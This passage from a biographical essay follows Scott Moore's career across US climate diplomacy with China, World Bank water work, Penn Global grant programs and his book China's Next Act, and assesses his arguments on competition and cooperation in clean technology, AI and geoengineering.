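### "At least for now"

Moore told Hsu that many officials saw climate and health as the most promising areas of diplomacy with China, and hoped that work on them might also draw the country into the international system. This gave his portfolio strategic importance, even alongside trade and geopolitics.

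Moore seems to have shared the hope when he left. In September 2016 he published "Fishing Boat Diplomacy: How Maritime Cooperation Can Help U.S.-China Relations" in *Foreign Affairs*. Six years later, he told Hsu that the vision "has failed, at least for now", meaning that cooperation had neither dealt with the shared problems nor given the two countries a basis for a better relationship.

He had fresh evidence for the second part. The United States had tried to keep climate separate from more contentious subjects, and he said this had seemed to work for a while. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and Beijing suspended climate talks in retaliation. Beijing used climate cooperation to show displeasure, and could do so with little immediate harm to itself. It should have been reluctant to give up that cooperation if it had been steadying the relationship. There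 were still signs of informal contact, which is presumably one reason for the "at least for now".

The first part of his verdict is more debatable. Countries did adopt the Paris Agreement, and Hsu noted that the United States and China had worked together on methane at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference, which surprised her. Moore said that both countries had since adopted fairly ambitious domestic goals, and that diplomacy mattered less now that the main task was to meet them. On this view, cooperation may have helped the climate somewhat, even though it improved relations between the two countries much less than its supporters hoped.

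The Paris Agreement also left the collective action problem unsolved. Each country chooses its own contribution, and Hsu contrasted this approach with the failed attempt at a binding treaty in Copenhagen. Moore thought the world would eventually need a binding agreement with penalties for countries that break it. Beijing could fine the two provinces in the earlier example for overusing their river, but no government has authority over China and the United States. They would have to agree to the penalties themselves, and the Taiwan episode suggests how easily a dispute over another issue could end such an agreement.

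### The World Bank

Moore moved to the World Bank in 2016. His CV lists him as a project lead, while the Water Center at Penn describes him as a water resources management specialist in the bank's Water Global Practice. The titles may refer to different parts of the same job.

His main project on China was a study of the country's water sector, which he co-led with the Development Research Center of the State Council, a research body under China's cabinet. Another biography calls the project the China Water Governance Study. Its subject was close to that of his doctorate. As an academic, he had argued that research institutions and other outsiders could help governments cooperate over rivers, and he now worked for such an outsider, alongside Chinese state researchers. A state research body can get recommendations to officials who would never read a foreign journal, but it has less freedom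 to criticize the government than the independent groups Moore had in mind in his book.

The Water Center at Penn also lists him as a co-author of two of the bank's flagship reports, *High and Dry*, on climate change, water and the economy, and *Uncharted Waters*, on the economics of scarce and variable water supplies. In both, he returned from the politics of water to its costs, which he had written about in 2009. His biographies do not distinguish his contribution to either report from his colleagues'.

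After leaving the bank, Moore published two more papers on Chinese water policy. The first, published in *The China Quarterly* in March 2019, traces how the Yellow River plan gave way to stricter central control. He wrote the second, "Environmental Politics and Policy Reform in China: The Case of Water Sector Reform", with Winston Yu for *Water Policy* in 2020. It covers the sector he had studied at the bank.

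Moore left the World Bank in 2018, after helping to write one of its main reports on climate and water. On 18 July 2023 he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "The World Bank is Failing on Climate Change". He lists among his media appearances a *Washington Post* article from that November on how the bank's new president was handling "a clash over climate change".

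## The University of Pennsylvania, 2018 to 2026

Moore joined Penn Global, the university's office for international programs, in 2018. He told Baker that his main job at first was to support the Penn Wharton China Center in Beijing and the China Research and Engagement Fund, both of which Penn had set up in 2015. The center helps Penn's 12 schools run courses, research visits and alumni events in China, and the fund pays for Penn faculty to work there.

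Penn promised up to $10 million in matching grants over five years through the fund, according to Penn Vet, the university's veterinary school. The first 16 projects received nearly $3.8 million and had 35 Chinese partner institutions. Their subjects included air pollution, child development and dairy farming. Moore helped faculty design research on subjects such as climate change, artificial intelligence and gene editing, according to his biography at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

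### From China to the rest of the world

The pandemic stopped Penn Global's grants for two years. When they resumed in fall 2021, Moore oversaw four funds, one each for China, India and Africa, and one for the whole world. The Africa fund was new and came from a $5 million gift by Wendy and Wayne Holman, part of which was for student financial aid, according to Penn Global (2022).

| Year of award | New projects | Total |
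|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | $1.2 million |
| 2023 | 19 | $1.7 million |
| 2024 | 24 | $1.5 million |
| 2025 | 16 | nearly $1 million |
| 2026 | 17 | not stated |

Awards in these rounds averaged between about $57,000 and $89,000, while the first China projects had averaged nearly $240,000. China also became a small part of the program. Only one project in 2022 was mainly about China, and it used computer vision to help pig farmers. Of the 24 projects in Penn Global's *2024 Grant Program Awardees*, the Africa fund supported 12 and the China fund supported one, on planning cities for driverless cars. Penn Global's *2025 Awardees* again includes only one project mainly about China, on the welfare and education of Chinese children. Penn did not necessarily turn away proposals on China. The Holmans' money had to go to Africa, and pandemic travel rules made fieldwork in China difficult for years.

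In *Projects and Initiatives*, Moore describes the grants as a $15 million portfolio that awards more than $1 million a year. Penn Global puts the total at over $13.5 million since 2011, seven years before he arrived. Moore's figure may include other money. Much of Penn Global's total must predate him, since the four rounds from 2022 to 2025 add up to only about $5.4 million.

Moore also wrote the first successful funding proposal for the China Education Initiative, which began in 2022. Many students wanted a shorter stay in China than a semester abroad, so the initiative combines courses at Penn with brief, intensive trips. Moore taught one of the courses, on sustainability. He also directed the At-Risk Scholars Program, which brings academics and journalists to Penn when war or disaster threatens their lives. It has taken in people from Afghanistan, Ukraine and Venezuela.

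Moore also led Penn's delegations to the United Nations climate conferences. For the 2023 conference in Dubai, he secured a pavilion in the official zone and coordinated nearly two dozen events with more than 20 people from Penn. He used the conferences to follow China's diplomacy. On *COP27 Dispatch*, a Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast from the 2022 conference in Egypt, he discussed China's role in getting "loss and damage" (money for countries that climate change has already harmed) onto the agenda. After the 2024 conference, he wrote that the talks would struggle to make progress on finance unless China and other large developing countries contributed more.

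### His titles

Penn's political science department made Moore a practice professor in 2023, after four years as a lecturer. The university's Center for East Asian Studies (2023) congratulated him on 31 August.

Sources differ on Moore's current administrative title. His CV of April 2026 lists him as "Director, China Programs & Strategic Initiatives", but Penn Wharton China Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from February 2026, calls him Managing Director of Global Initiatives, Research, and Strategy, as does Brookings. He was still using the old title in late 2025. It appears in his biography at Just Security, which published an article of his on 2 December, and in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *After COP30*, an event held after that November's climate conference. The change therefore probably came between December 2025 and February 2026, and the CV is probably out of date.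 The Kleinman Center's profile seems only partly updated, with the new title in one paragraph and the old one in another.

In his new, broader post, Moore oversees the whole Global Initiatives division, including faculty engagement, strategy, communications and affiliated centers such as the one in Beijing, according to Penn Global's staff page.

### Pressure over ties with China

By then, the federal government was scrutinizing universities' foreign ties much more closely. Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires American universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. In May 2025 the Education Department began investigating Penn's reports, as The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Department of Education opens investigation into Penn over ‘inaccurate’ foreign donation disclosures* (2025). The department said that 61 of the 115 disclosures Penn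 had filed that January were late, and objected to Penn's practice of concealing some donors' names. It also asked Penn to identify staff who worked on research with foreign institutions or on international student visas.

The investigation was still ongoing in January 2026, when Penn agreed to use a new government reporting portal (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn to 'comply' with Department of Education foreign funding policies*, 2026). A month later, Penn ranked fifth among American universities for foreign funding in federal data covering the years since 1986 (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026).

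The reporting law has little direct bearing on Moore's grants because it covers money that comes to Penn from abroad, while his office gives Penn's own money to Penn faculty. Penn Global said these awards would generally be between $15,000 and $70,000. The choice of partners could cause more trouble. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Select Committee Investigation* (2026), a report on Harvard's relationships with Chinese organizations that the committee tied to the military and to human rights abuses. Two of the first projects under Penn's China fund, three years before Moore arrived, had the PLA General Hospital and the Fourth Military Medical University among their partners. The projects were about heart imaging and dentistry, but partnerships with military medical institutions would be much harder to defend now.

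Penn's China programs nevertheless continued. The provost and two deans went to Beijing in October 2025 for the center's tenth anniversary, and the center awarded its first residency grants, which let Penn researchers work there for up to ten days. More than 300 new students and parents attended its orientation event in June 2025. Undergraduates in a course about US–China relations met officials from the Chinese foreign ministry and the American embassy. In 2026 the China fund was still accepting applications, and three of the 20 travel courses that Penn Global announced for 2026–27 go to China.

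Penn has good reason to publicize what it keeps running, and these counts would omit any project that a professor decided not to propose. The drop in grant money in 2025 is poor evidence of federal pressure over China, because Penn Global made those awards in April, before the investigation began, and supported one project on China, the same number as in 2024. Most of the drop came from projects in Africa, whose number fell from 12 to seven. The clearest effect was on travel. Penn staff advised international students to check their visa and immigration documents before joining a course abroad, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *How 2025-26 Penn Global Seminar courses are navigating an ‘uncertain’ international travel* (2025).

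### *China's Next Act*

Moore's second book, *China's Next Act*, came out of a course he taught in 2020 and 2021 on the politics of science, technology and the environment in China. He had found few academic books that covered these subjects in depth. He recalled in Oxford University Press' *What's next for China?* that he had also dealt with them at the State Department, where his portfolio ranged from nuclear waste to the Ebola response. Oxford published the book in 2022. Its seven chapters include ones on public health, the environment, scientific talent, data and the regulation of new technologies.

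In *China's Next Act*, Moore argues that competition can do a lot of good in clean technology, while the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology require cooperation with China. People usually assume that countries must cooperate on climate and compete on technology, which he called "approximately backwards" in an interview with Jakes.

A stable climate is a global public good. It benefits people in every country, but one country usually can't supply it alone, so cutting emissions is a collective action problem, like the two provinces' overuse of their river. Solar panels are different because the country that makes the cheapest ones earns the export income, and its customers burn less coal as a side effect. If China and the United States each try to win that market, they may spend more on clean energy than they would under a climate agreement. Moore had been making a version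 of this argument since February 2020, when he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* with Tarun Chhabra and Dominic Tierney that competition with China could help fight climate change.

For AI and gene editing, a race has the opposite effect. A company or country afraid of falling behind has a reason to skip safety tests, and people elsewhere may suffer if something goes wrong. Strict rules in one country may also just send risky work to another. Moore's examples include He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. Since China and the United States lead in many of these technologies, rules that either of them rejects would leave much of the danger in place.

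Moore's remarks to Baker reveal a tension in the argument about clean technology. He thought Xi Jinping seemed serious about China's September 2020 promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2060. The cost looked affordable to him over several decades, but in the short run the spending had to compete with jobs and energy security. Much of the technology existed but was not ready for commercial use at the scale needed. Moore was most pessimistic about international relations, because China would almost certainly need trade and cooperation with the United States and other economies to succeed.

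Competition therefore helps the climate when governments pay for research and factories, and can hurt it when they shut out each other's goods. Governments sometimes face a painful choice between human rights and the climate. In a favorable review of *China's Next Act*, the Asian Review of Books noted that Xinjiang supplies half the world's polysilicon, a vital material for solar panels, so a boycott over human rights there would make solar power more expensive.

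A different problem with the case for cooperation on AI is that the two governments trust each other least on the technologies they consider most important. Moore offered three strategies. Governments can "ring-fence" a common interest from disputes over other subjects, which he thought would work best for narrow technical issues such as nuclear security. They can build coalitions that include China in setting technical standards but keep it from dictating them. Companies, universities and local governments can also work together when national governments will not.

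Jakes asked whether such contacts achieve anything if the national governments are not open to the results. Moore conceded that they were a "second-best option" and could not replace diplomacy. This limitation is serious for AI, because a university can help draft a safety standard but cannot make a Chinese or American company follow it.

Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, admired the book but objected that it too often treats China as a single actor and says little about the agencies, state companies and local governments that shape its policy. Moore would agree that these groups matter, since he complained to Jakes about a "reductionist view" of China and said that its technology firms have very different interests from the Party's. But Freeman's objection is strong because his third strategy depends on these groups. Foreign partners need to know how much a Chinese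 firm or city can do before Beijing stops it, and Moore had studied this kind of question in his work on provinces and rivers.

### AI and biotechnology since the book

Moore has published little on AI since 2022. None of the selected articles on his CV and website is solely about AI, though the CV lists a forthcoming chapter on China's digital development and a 2026 review of a book on how China governs its digital economy. His Just Security biography lists biotechnology, clean energy, quantum systems and robotics among his interests, but not AI. He therefore still makes his case for working with China on AI mainly in the book, which came out before ChatGPT.

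He has said much more about biotechnology. In April 2022 he and Abigail Coplin argued in *ChinaFile* that closing the United States to Chinese biotech would do "far more harm than good". They wanted the government to address legitimate security concerns while preserving the openness that helps American science. Moore expected China's "frothy" biotech sector to cool but remain a major source of growth for decades. He spoke about the industry at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, and Axios included him in a 2024 article on how limits on Chinese biotech could threaten America's lead.

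### Advising the Defense Department

Moore also advised the American military while at Penn. He was a consultant to the China Strategic Futures Group at US Indo-Pacific Command from 2020 to 2024, then a senior advisor in the Office of the Secretary of Defense until 2025. Brookings lists him as a former Climate Security Advisor at the Department of Defense and also describes him as an advisor on China and strategic competition. These are probably different descriptions of the same two jobs.

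His public biographies do not describe what he wrote or recommended, so his influence is impossible to judge. But he was helping the military think about rivalry with China while he also ran programs that depended on Chinese cooperation.

### Climate policy without cooperation

In his recent research, Moore assumes that the two governments will not cooperate on climate soon. He has directed Penn Global's Climate Security and Geopolitics Project since 2024, and in 2025 he held a fellowship at the Wilson Center to study how countries could make progress anyway. The options included investing in new energy technologies and imposing border carbon adjustments, which are charges on imports based on the emissions from making them.

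In 2025, Moore and Craig Martin published "Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance" in the *Harvard International Law Journal*. They had also co-written a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article about solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Moore reproduces part of that article in *Book a talk*, including the example of Make Sunsets, a California startup that in 2022 began launching balloons filled with sulphate particles.

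One country might be able to cool the planet through geoengineering without asking any other, although no country can stop global warming by cutting only its own emissions. If a country did this after a deadly heat wave and the rains then failed in a neighboring country, the neighbor might blame the cooling whether or not it was the cause, and scientists might be unable to settle the matter quickly. Moore and Eyck Freymann had already argued in 2023 that Beijing and Washington share an interest in rules for geoengineering experiments. This fits the book's argument that dangerous technologies call for cooperation.

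The other 2025 paper, written with Madeleine Craig-Scheckman for *Resources Policy*, compares the competitiveness of the American and Chinese lithium-ion battery industries. In an accompanying article in *The Hill*, Moore and Craig-Scheckman wrote that Chinese firms control more than 70 percent of the world's battery manufacturing capacity, and proposed more recycling to make the United States less dependent on them. Recycling can recover valuable metals, but it will be slow to replace imports in a growing market, because most electric car batteries stay in use for years.

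Moore's battery work also shows how competition with China can conflict with climate goals. Cheap Chinese batteries are good for the climate, but he sees American dependence on them as a security risk. A podcast he recorded with Elizabeth Economy and Joanna Lewis ended with a suggestion for reducing this conflict: Washington might negotiate deals with Chinese companies to keep American industries competitive.

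Moore has two more books in progress, according to his CV. Stanford University Press is considering the manuscript of *Climate Wars*, about US–China rivalry and clean technology. He describes *Leapfrog*, about China's efforts to become a technology superpower, as in development for "Yale University Press or similar". Neither press has announced a book.

His latest research is about how China uses climate policy to win friends. In *The Cost of Ceding the Field to China on Climate Change*, published in August 2025, Moore called the American withdrawal from international negotiations even worse for national security than for the climate. The United States had just sent nobody to the UN's midyear climate talks in Bonn for the first time in their 30-year history.

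He planned to develop the subject in a Penn seminar scheduled for 1 December 2026. According to Penn's announcement, *Can China Solve Climate Change?*, Moore uses a new dataset on China's climate diplomacy and finance to argue that Chinese leaders adjust their language and funding to each audience. Pacific island states, Pakistan and even Russia take climate change seriously and expect China to discuss it, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention.

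Such data could show that China treats its partners differently, but it would be harder to establish why. China also exports solar panels and builds power plants for profit, so some of the pattern may reflect what each country wants to buy. Comparing climate finance with China's other lending to the same countries would help separate diplomacy from ordinary business.
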